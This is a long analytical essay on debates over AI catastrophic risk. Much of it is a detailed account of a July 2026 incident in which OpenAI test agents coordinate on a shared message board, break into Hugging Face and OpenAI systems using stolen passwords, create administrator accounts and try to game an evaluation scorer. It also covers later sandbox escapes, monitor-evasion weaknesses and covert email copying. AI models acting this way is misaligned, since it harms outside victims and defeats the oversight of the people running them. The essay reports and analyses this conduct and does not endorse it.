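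The figure for doctors doesn't measure how much they used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to a survey that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, because that use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Alexander's better argument is that slow adoption in most of the economy makes little difference to the danger. He is mainly worried about AI companies, governments and armed forces, and a hospital's caution doesn't slow down a company that uses its own models to build better ones.

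He also doesn't accept the limits on how fast AI can progress. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so he thinks self-driving cars took decades because AI learns inefficiently from data. He thinks developers can improve that efficiency. One reader, who had taught people to ride motorcycles, was less sure. Learners turn the handlebars left to go right without being told to, and often don't believe it when they find out. People may have evolved abilities that make such skills easy, and AI would have to acquire those abilities some other way.

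Alexander thinks the most important disagreement is about self-improvement. He and his colleagues expect that within two to ten years AI will improve itself so much that its present limits no longer matter. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main bottlenecks are outside the AI, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. This argument is convincing for factories and drug trials, but less so for research inside an AI company, which faces far fewer outside obstacles.

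The third dispute is about whether superintelligence is a coherent idea. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale. Alexander replies that size is hard to define too, yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person. Another of their disagreements should be easier to test. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level, and says that someone in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were as good as forecasters could get.

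Narayanan and Kapoor say he misunderstood them. They think human ability depends on tools, including AI, and has no fixed biological limit. The correction is fair, but it makes the prediction harder to disprove, because a human team can hardly lose if it can use the same AI it is competing against. The prediction about persuasion has a similar problem. The essay discounts an experiment in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. By that reasoning, an AI that was extremely good at raising money would not refute the prediction.

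Fourth, Alexander disputes the idea that people can control AI without aligning it. He agrees that control is valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people. But in the essay's examples, such as filtering phishing emails, the attackers have limited resources and the defences aren't secretly on their side. He cites James Mickens's joke that a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals, but nothing will protect you from Mossad. Intelligence agencies have good computer security, but they also check whether their staff are spies.

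The fifth dispute is about what Narayanan and Kapoor call "speculative" risks, meaning risks whose true probability might be zero and where more research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but better measurements later ruled out an impact. The essay puts catastrophic misalignment in this category and nuclear war in a different one, because we can't find out by measurement whether there will be a war.

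Alexander answers that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, by a factor of ten in one case. He likens the essay's position to thinking, in early March 2020, that a COVID pandemic was too speculative to worry about. He is right that uncertainty isn't a reason to assume safety, and the asteroid was worth tracking at 2%. But the essay does recommend responding to misalignment, with more research and with precautions that help either way. It objects mainly to basing severe restrictions on probabilities that nobody can check. Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% gives that objection some support.

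Finally, Alexander criticises the essay for not planning beyond the world it describes. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such planning to trying to predict electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution, which nobody could usefully have done. Alexander guesses that they have a span of 50 to 100 years in mind. Even then, he argues, people should take some basic precautions, just as doctors should have prescribed fewer antibiotics decades ago. This argument supports cheap precautions but gives no way to decide how much to spend on expensive ones. Alexander still considers Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies", since both sides want transparency rules, whistleblower protection and reports of AI incidents.

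### What the essay's authors have said since

Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to answer Alexander point by point, because they thought he had mostly talked past them. Their guide says that some readers had misunderstood the essay too. Interest in the essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, which they found strange because they had predicted that AI would affect society slowly, not that it would stop improving. So they don't think a breakthrough should count against them either.

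Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they should have explained that "normal" doesn't mean predictable. For example, the effects of AI companions and flattering chatbots on some users surprised most observers. They also cite a 2021 essay by Kokotajlo that predicted the technology very accurately but was mostly wrong about its social effects. They think that if their own view is wrong, it will probably be entirely wrong.

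*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a critique of the essay, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be true, but it isn't evidence against the essay. The journalist Derek Thompson made a more useful criticism when he accepted the essay's account of jobs and economic growth but not of the dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026).

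They explain there that their argument about misuse never relied on slow adoption, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to change how it works. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. They don't expect this to go smoothly, and say that schools, hospitals and power grids face a real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

They still prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and recover from them. For example, companies and governments could pay people to find software flaws and check orders for synthetic biology materials. Automated tools have been better than people at finding some software flaws for years. Anyone could download them, and they became a core part of cyber defence. Keeping powerful models out of most people's hands would delay access by a few months at most, because freely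 available models soon catch up.

The 2025 essay told policymakers to reject this alternative. The 2026 essay softens that position a little, allowing that restricting access might help in the short run. It also admits that the American government has done very little to build resilience. This is a serious practical weakness, because resilience can't protect anyone until it is built. But the government's inaction is also a problem for people who favour strict controls, because the same government would have to enforce them for years.

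### Accident, misuse and structural risk

Another criticism of effective altruists is that they worry too much about accidents and too little about misuse and structural risk. Carlsmith's 5% estimate excludes deliberate misuse, such as a dictator using perfectly obedient AI to seize permanent power. He chose to write about one danger and didn't claim that the others were small, but anyone who treats his figure as the total risk from AI will underestimate that risk.

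People also use "accident" in different ways. A takeover by misaligned AI is an accident in the broad sense, because nobody intended it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) instead groups accidents with misuse as one route to extinction and treats misaligned goals as another. It describes a drug-design system that researchers showed could generate thousands of possible chemical weapons. The system hadn't malfunctioned or developed goals of its own, and aligning it better with its user's wishes would only have made it more dangerous if that user meant harm.

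Some critics go further and say that talk of extinction attracts investment in AI and distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that such talk caused the recent investment boom. They think ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the concern about extinction. This doesn't address Landau-Taylor's complaint, which was mostly about how the laboratories got started years earlier. Alexander adds that at major AI conferences, papers on subjects like bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. But that ratio covers AI researchers in general, so it doesn't show what effective altruists prioritize.

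In most realistic disasters, the three kinds of risk would be hard to separate. The accident Carlsmith describes depends partly on competition, because he expects the least responsible developers to use dangerous systems first and pressure others to follow, especially if safety precautions make a product slower or more expensive. The power-seeking AI in his scenario might also bribe or blackmail people, or help a dictator who thinks he is using it.

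In a smaller example, two companies could each cut their safety tests to launch first. The cuts leave one company's agent poorly protected, which makes it easier for criminals to use it to break into a bank. The break-in gives the agent an opportunity to attack other networks, and it does so without being told to.

Because some disasters may need both a misaligned system and a reckless race, it is misleading to ask what share of the risk comes from each. If there were ten equally likely disasters, of which two needed only a misaligned system, two needed only a reckless race, and six needed both, then solving misalignment would prevent eight of them, and so would ending the race. An effective altruist could correctly say that misalignment is involved in 80% of the disasters, and a critic could correctly say the same about competition.

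The categories matter more for choosing what to do. Alignment research can't stop someone from giving an aligned model a terrible order. Keeping powerful models in a few companies may hinder terrorists, but it also gives those companies more power. Better computer security protects against both human hackers and runaway agents, so people on all sides have good reason to support it. The criticism was fair to much of the movement's early writing about AI, but it is less fair to the leaders at the 2026 summit, most of whom wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power.

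### What has changed since 2025

The economy has so far behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In 2026 Thompson found that growth was average and American unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But customers have been quick to pay for AI, as Anthropic's revenue shows, and Alexander thinks spending may be the simplest measure of how much AI matters to them. The two trends are compatible because companies can buy a technology long before they reorganise around it.

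The evidence on control has been worse for the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor expected a badly behaved system to fail in tests where it could do little harm, but in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, during a test. The essay also counted the ability to look inside a model as one of the defenders' advantages, but most tools for doing this helped very little in Sheshadri and colleagues' audits. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim in their guide that controlling AI without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" now looks too confident. Still, a failed test or a missed goal is far from a permanent loss of human power.

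Carlsmith's first two premises seem more likely to be true than they did in 2021, since companies now sell AI agents that can plan and work for hours. Treating both as certain and keeping his other figures gives an overall probability of 9.9%. A much higher or lower estimate requires different probabilities for premises 3 to 5.

Further audits and experience with real products should help people assess premise 3. Premise 5 is mostly a matter of judgement, because nobody has seen, or can test in advance, how governments would respond to a trillion dollars of damage from AI that was still trying to gain power. Narayanan and Kapoor made a more modest prediction that people can soon check. They said in 2025 that the world in 2027 would look much the same.

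## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Hugging Face is a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, meaning models that can run programs and keep working on a task by themselves. Between 11 and 13 July, these agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to or knew they were doing it.

Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both safety groups. OpenAI let the three examine its records on its premises for six days.

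### From notes to an attack

The trouble began in May, during training unrelated to hacking. OpenAI had accidentally given some agents tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach. One agent had to fill in a spreadsheet, and another needed a protein database. On 12 May the second agent used a shared internal service to leave a note asking other agents to upload the missing file if they found it. Other agents came across such notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May an OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet without permission.

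On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test, but those on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the shared service offline, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, before its incident response leaders understood that agents were using the service to work together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them.

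The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into software using a specific flaw. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in separate environments and gave some of them enough computing time to run for days. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

On 8 July an agent with an impossible task set up a new message board. Over the next five days roughly 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords that users had left exposed online, and by the afternoon of 11 July about 700 agents had joined the attack.

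Those 700 were 58% of the agents that ever used the board, but no more than about 3.5% of all the agents OpenAI had started. The second figure is low mainly because few agents found the board. Wijk and colleagues put participation at over 90% among the agents active on the board that day. At least one agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it, but this was unusual.

### What the agents were after

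According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues say that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got each answer, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that scorer.

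OpenAI wasn't running any such check. The agents could have handed in their answers and received full marks. (Words like "concluded" are shorthand for what the models wrote in their working notes, which the investigators could read.)

Impossible tasks seem to have pushed agents towards cheating. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI can remove broken tasks from a test, but its customers will also sometimes ask for things that can't be done.

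OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original, and training rewarded the result. Over one training run, agents probed their surroundings more and more.

Bostrom and Turner disagree over whether reinforcement learning leads an AI to tamper with its reward. The agents in this incident did try to tamper with their scoring, so Bostrom's warning was right about these models. But Turner may still be right about reinforcement learning, since the agents developed the habit in badly built exercises that rewarded it.

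OpenAI chose the dates the independent investigation covered and could remove confidential material, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without telling readers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, because there was far too much material for three people to read and AI agents did most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it lied to them.

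### The damage, and who noticed

By OpenAI's count, the agents ran their own code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's production system, obtained internal passwords and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* adds that the agents could have changed Hugging Face's private source code, but that the company found no sign of changes to public models or datasets. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said in November that nobody had stolen critical data. His statement can only be true if the four private repositories weren't critical.

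Hugging Face caught the attack itself and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It reported the break-in to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

OpenAI found out because agents were also breaking into OpenAI. An alarm went off on 19 July, and the next day staff realised that the passwords they had found matched those stolen from Hugging Face. OpenAI had taken nine days to discover that agents in its test were attacking another company. Responders then removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and they shut down the research model over the following days, although another version of it turned up on 29 July.

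The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts more weight on this second break-in. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, he says that OpenAI lost "a big chunk" of its own computing infrastructure to the agents. OpenAI confirms in its report that the agents gained administrator control of one group of its machines and access to some connected services, but it says customer data was unaffected.

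### Other cases in 2026

Several other AI systems took unauthorised actions outside their tests or tasks that year. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists four of them:

- Between April and July, Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of three organisations.
- In May, one of Google's Gemini models broke into three companies, partly by guessing passwords.
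- In June, an OpenAI research agent accessed an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics.
- In July, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a murder.

Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026) describes how an agent in a British government test invented identities to plant malware. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. In one case they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. In September an OpenAI research model got limited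 access to the internet.

The Hugging Face incident brings the number of publicised cases to nine. At least three have been traced to human misconfiguration: the September escape, and the Claude and Gemini break-ins, which together reached six organisations. Hugging Face is harder to classify, because the agents escaped mostly through previously unknown software flaws, but OpenAI's decision to carry on after the June alarm was a human mistake. The nine cases are a poor sample, because OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

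A misconfiguration explains how a model reached the internet, but not why it then started guessing a company's passwords. Internet access made that possible, not inevitable.

### What each side had expected

People who fear an accidental catastrophe had predicted something like this. Agents with the ordinary goal of passing a test collected passwords, administrator rights and helpers, which is consistent with Carlsmith's argument. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. Their cooperation is also a problem for safety plans in which one AI watches another, because those plans depend on the two not colluding.

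Sceptics can point to the test conditions. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack software, had switched off the filters that normally block such work, and had given some agents far more time than customers get. It calls the incident "an outlier scenario". When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software used in its products, the agents' tendency to attack outside systems fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

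The word "outlier" doesn't fit well with what happened in May, when agents working on spreadsheets and protein data were already exchanging messages and looking for ways onto the internet. OpenAI describes its hundredfold figure as preliminary, and a hundredfold reduction could still leave many misbehaving agents at a company that runs them in enormous numbers. If 1,000 agents would misbehave without the safeguards, 10 still would with them, and a single agent started the message board.

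Sceptics have a stronger argument when they say that ordinary security would have prevented much of this. OpenAI had given many agents the same password for the shared service, and it didn't stop the test when an alarm went off. Companies have known for decades how to avoid both mistakes. But Narayanan and Kapoor's case for controlling AI without aligning it depends on companies getting ordinary security right, and OpenAI, one of the best-funded AI companies in the world, failed to do so here.

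The harm was limited, as sceptics say. The containment is less impressive, because the victim did most of it and many of the agents stopped early on 12 July for reasons the investigators couldn't explain. The incident therefore supports the worried side's account of how an accident could start, but gives the sceptics one good example of an accident ending with limited harm.

### What it can't show about extinction

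In November Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at "close to zero". Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) points out that this is his personal judgement, and that the incident doesn't establish a rate for future catastrophes. The much higher estimates common among safety researchers are also personal judgements.

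How much the incident should change someone's estimate of extinction risk depends on how much more likely they think it was in a world heading for extinction than in one that isn't. If they think it was twice as likely, the median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament, who gave extinction a 3% chance, should move to 5.8%, and the median superforecaster should move from 0.4% to 0.8%. They would still disagree by a factor of about seven. Someone who thinks that clumsy accidents were bound to happen in either world should hardly change their estimate at all.

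The incident is most relevant to Carlsmith's third premise, about how hard it is to build safe systems. It provides very little evidence about his fifth, that people permanently lose control. A system that threatened humanity would have to stop people from turning it off. These agents had spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist, and OpenAI turned them off once it knew what they were doing.

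Nobody knows whether the models would have done something much worse if it had helped them pass. Wijk and colleagues had to leave out both that question and how the behaviour arose in training. METR had earlier called for independent investigations of both, according to The Decoder. OpenAI has studied the training, but outsiders haven't confirmed its findings.

### Did it work as a warning shot?

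A warning shot is a limited accident serious enough to change what developers or governments do. Optimists expect several before any catastrophe, and expect people to learn from them. After the investigation, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the incident was "a major warning shot" and might be the last.

The weeks before the attack weaken the optimists' case. OpenAI had warnings in May, in late June and on 4 July, and it restarted its cyber tests three days after the last one.

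The company took further steps after the attack, stopping all work on the research model on 25 July. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it said that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training.

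On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get onto the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found new ways to escape, which OpenAI closed, but no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

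The most expensive step may have been OpenAI's decision to hold back a new model, since doing so can mean giving up a lot of expected revenue. In late September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Hindustan Times complains that AI companies keep calling for a slowdown and never seem to follow through. That's a little unfair to OpenAI, which paused twice, but the pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and the first covered only part of its training. They gave the company time for repairs but made little difference to when more powerful systems will arrive.

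The repairs weren't complete either. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't checked the fixes. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them.

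Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that some unreleased models at the leading companies have shown signs of concealing their reasoning. If the sources are right, Cotra's fear that there may be no further warning is easier to understand, because investigators could reconstruct the July attack largely because the agents wrote down their plans.

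### What governments did

Senators from both parties soon sent OpenAI questions about the incident, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). One of them, the Republican Josh Hawley, called the company's decisions "reckless", according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). Hawley also chaired a hearing on 30 September, which Altman declined to attend. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley argued developers should pay for the damage their systems cause, and that senators disagreed over whether slowing down would give China the lead. The day before the hearing, a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI, asking a California court to bar the company's agents from accessing other people's computers without permission.

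President Trump said that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes". The main federal response so far has been a voluntary accord with AI companies and a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Trump created the task force on 4 October under his intelligence director, Jay Clayton, and its recommendations are due in 120 days, around 1 February 2027. Clayton has said that developers are responsible if their products hack a website, and MeriTalk reports that the task force is considering mandatory incident reports. A reporting rule might have helped in July if it had required OpenAI to report the takeover of its shared service, because Hugging Face didn't know for days whose agents had attacked it.

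Later federal activity has mostly concerned misuse. The Justice Department set up its own task force in November to deal with foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Senator Maggie Hassan is planning hearings in the new Congress after government testers got four popular chatbots to help plan terrorist attacks. As of mid-November, she was still urging Congress to pass AI safety legislation, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026).

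Part of the correction that optimists expect has therefore happened. OpenAI contained the September escape, whereas in July it took nine days to learn about the attack. It also gave outsiders unusual access and held back a product. But it made these changes voluntarily and can reverse them, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. The government has done nothing like the cuts to nuclear power that Carlsmith had in mind when he wrote about how countries might respond to an AI disaster.

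A sceptic can fairly answer that a break-in with little lasting damage didn't justify such a drastic response. But if small accidents lead only to small changes, people may not get the strong response they are counting on until an accident has done far more harm. The Super Intelligence Force's recommendations will be an early test, especially if they include compulsory reporting and Congress or the president acts on them. Another test will be whether the developer or the victim notices the next serious incident first.

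## The political criticism of effective altruism in autumn 2026

While senators were questioning OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, the Trump administration turned against the people who had been warning about AI. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He called for a pause and wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The conservative blogger DataRepublican wrote in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* that the post had 170 million views. Later that week Amodei published his essay asking AI companies to slow down together.

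Trump responded on 14 September by calling the idea of AI taking over the world "a hoax". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X in the same few days. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the armed forces. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

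The administration had several reasons for attacking effective altruism. Forlini (2026) explains in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that it wants to avoid regulating AI because it fears falling behind China, and because a slowdown could hurt a stock market that depends heavily on AI companies. Attacking an unfamiliar movement whose members mostly lean left is easier than arguing with the majority of Americans who worry about AI. The Pentagon also had a quarrel with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for some purposes.

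### The memo and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The next week, a memo attacking the movement circulated in the White House. Its author is a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work there, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, though some reports call it a White House memo.

The adviser wrote in the memo that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline", and that it puts foreigners before citizens, hypothetical future people before the living, and "shrimp over families". The adviser named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the builders of the movement's network and called their connections "the Anthropic knot". The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", but did not link any of them to Dario Amodei.

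The pipeline charge has some basis, since the movement's donors have paid for many of the courses and fellowships that bring people into AI safety. The charge about priorities is a caricature, since respondents to the 2024 survey gave slightly more of the movement's resources to people in need now than to longtermist causes. The claim that Dario Amodei is a founder of the movement is also doubtful. He was close to some of its early leaders, but other people started its first organisations. Daniela Amodei has said that she doesn't identify with the term "effective altruism".

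David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, makes the broader accusation that organisations tied to the movement form a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which pushes for regulation that would make the United States less competitive. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that the Bull Moose Project, an America First group, had claimed months earlier that the movement spent $5.9 billion in six years on political causes, lobbying and grants. Compact's *misanthropic altruism* gives a figure of $1.25 billion for six grantmakers in 2025.

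Neither figure shows how much the movement spent on the politics of AI. Coefficient Giving, its largest funder, had directed a little over $4 billion to all its causes by June 2025, so the $5.9 billion almost certainly includes a lot of money for causes unrelated to AI, such as malaria nets. Sacks is right that the movement pays for advocacy. But AI companies and their investors also lobby, and a fair comparison would need to include what each side spent on the politics of AI.

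Other criticism concerns China. In *'Effective Altruists' Want China To Win The AI Race*, Erwin cites the movement's principle of helping all of humanity, but people can hold that principle without wanting China to win. The more serious worry is that China would gain if America slowed down alone. Amodei's proposal depends on countries cooperating, and critics can reasonably doubt that they will.

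### The Stanford Review's investigation

On 29 October The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published the most detailed case that the movement had organised the warnings. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government-imposed slowdown. Wang claims that effective altruists exploited the Hugging Face incident, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Coxon's resignation.

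On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Two days later the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that asked the government to slow down automated AI development. It acknowledged "organizational support" from two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI.

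Wang then looks for ties between these people and the movement, mainly through Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler.

| Link | Type of evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelight and Encode supported the letter | The letter's own statement | They helped to organise it |
| The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports Encode | Funding | A donor body close to the movement helps pay for one organiser |
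| FTX's charitable fund gave $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, where Hedley was a director in 2024 and 2025 | Funding of a former employer | Very little, because FTX collapsed before 2024 |
| Coefficient Giving provides most of the Forecasting Research Institute's money, and Hedley advises the institute | Funding of another organisation | Hedley works with a group the movement funds |
| Hedley joined the movement's forum in 2015 and spoke at its conference in 2016 | Personal involvement | He has known the movement for years |
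| Adler worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, founded by Jason Crawford | Former job | Very little, even if Crawford were an effective altruist |
| Adler gave to a political committee funded mostly by a group that Anthropic funds | Shared political cause | He and Anthropic supported the same committee |
| Anthropic ranks second among Lieu's campaign contributors and first among Obernolte's | Political donations | People at Anthropic wanted to support both men |

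Only the Encode link connects money from donors close to the movement with an organiser of the letter. That money is general support, so it doesn't show that the fund asked for the letter or knew about it. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't fit well in a campaign to spread alarm, since it ran the tournament in which superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at about 0.4%.

Wang calls Crawford a "fellow effective altruist", but Crawford is better known for progress studies, a separate movement that looks for ways to speed up scientific and economic progress. American law forbids companies to give directly to candidates for Congress, so a company's place on a list of campaign donors reflects money from its employees or its political action committee. Adler made his donation in April, three months before the Hugging Face attack.

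The case against METR started on X. After Coxon's post, conservative users asked whether the warnings were a campaign, and one of them, Kevin Bass, traced funding for groups such as METR. DataRepublican writes that the search kept leading to effective altruism. METR has personal ties to the movement. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR, used to work at Open Philanthropy.

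But a grant to METR isn't a payment to Coxon. Connecting the two would require evidence that METR or its donors helped with his post, or at least knew about it beforehand. The ties are a better reason to check METR's work on the attack. OpenAI and Hugging Face have both confirmed in their own reports that the attack happened, so that fact doesn't depend on trusting METR or its funders.

### Coordination or common belief?

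The open letter's organisers were named in it, so there was clearly some coordination. Wang makes the larger claim that effective altruists planned a campaign that used the letter, the incident and the resignation. They can't have planned the incident, because OpenAI caused it by accident.

Shared connections are weak evidence of a plan because the field is small and the movement helped to staff it. If 60% of AI safety campaigners have a tie to the movement, in line with Coefficient Giving's survey, the chance that at least one of two campaigners picked at random has one is:

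1 − 0.4² = 0.84

If a coordinated campaign were certain to involve someone with a tie, finding one would multiply the odds of coordination by 1/0.84, or about 1.2. If coordination also guaranteed that both campaigns had ties, finding ties in both would multiply the odds by 1/0.6², or about 2.8. Hedley's tie is clear but Adler's is doubtful, so 1.2 fits this case better. A base rate below 60% would make the ties stronger evidence of coordination. But Wang searched through past jobs, forum accounts, donations and funders, and a search that wide will often turn up a tie.

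Better evidence would be a grant agreement that mentioned the letter, or messages in which its organisers settled the timing with Lieu's or Obernolte's staff. A draft of the letter from before 21 July would show that someone had wanted a slowdown and was waiting for an occasion, which is common in politics and not especially sinister. For Coxon, it would help to know who saw his post before he published it. NDTV reported in September that he left before his Anthropic shares vested, which makes a financial motive less likely but doesn't rule out help from campaigners.

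It is hard to tell who controls a group from who funded it, as the case of Humans First shows. This conservative group, which campaigns for AI regulation, grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, and its early money came from Open Philanthropy. Some Trump supporters therefore suspect it is a front. Its leader, Amy Kremer, who helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021, told the Washington Examiner that the group had separated from the center before she joined and has taken no money from Moskovitz.

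In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed the group's letter asking Trump to have powerful models examined and approved before release. Effective altruism may deserve some credit for starting the group. But Kremer says she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children, and Bannon is unlikely to have learned his distrust of technology companies from effective altruists.

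In November the Harvard Salient, a student paper, made a similar charge against the movement's recruiting. *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard* objects that the Centre for Effective Altruism pays recent graduates to organise on campus and win over students. The recruiting is real and, judging by Coefficient Giving's survey, seems to work. Whether it is indoctrination depends on whether organisers hide who pays them and whether students feel free to disagree and leave.

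### Gebru, Torres and present harms

The movement's critics on the left also think it is powerful, but accuse it of building AI rather than obstructing it. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres set out this view in a 2024 paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle". The acronym covers seven ideologies, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies inspired the race to build AGI, and that some of their ideas descend from twentieth-century eugenics.

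On this account, people who say they want to save humanity from AGI have funded and staffed the companies trying to build it, and the talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm those companies are already doing, for example to badly paid data labelers and people whose work is used without consent. Gebru and Torres also argue on engineering grounds that developers should build systems for well-defined tasks, because nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything.

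The history of GPT-3 supports much of the first charge, at least against a small group of safety-minded researchers. Even if the eugenics argument is right about where the ideas came from, it doesn't show whether advanced AI is dangerous. The engineering argument looks stronger after the Hugging Face incident, because it began with agents whose tasks had nothing to do with hacking. Many effective altruists would agree with Gebru and Torres about that.

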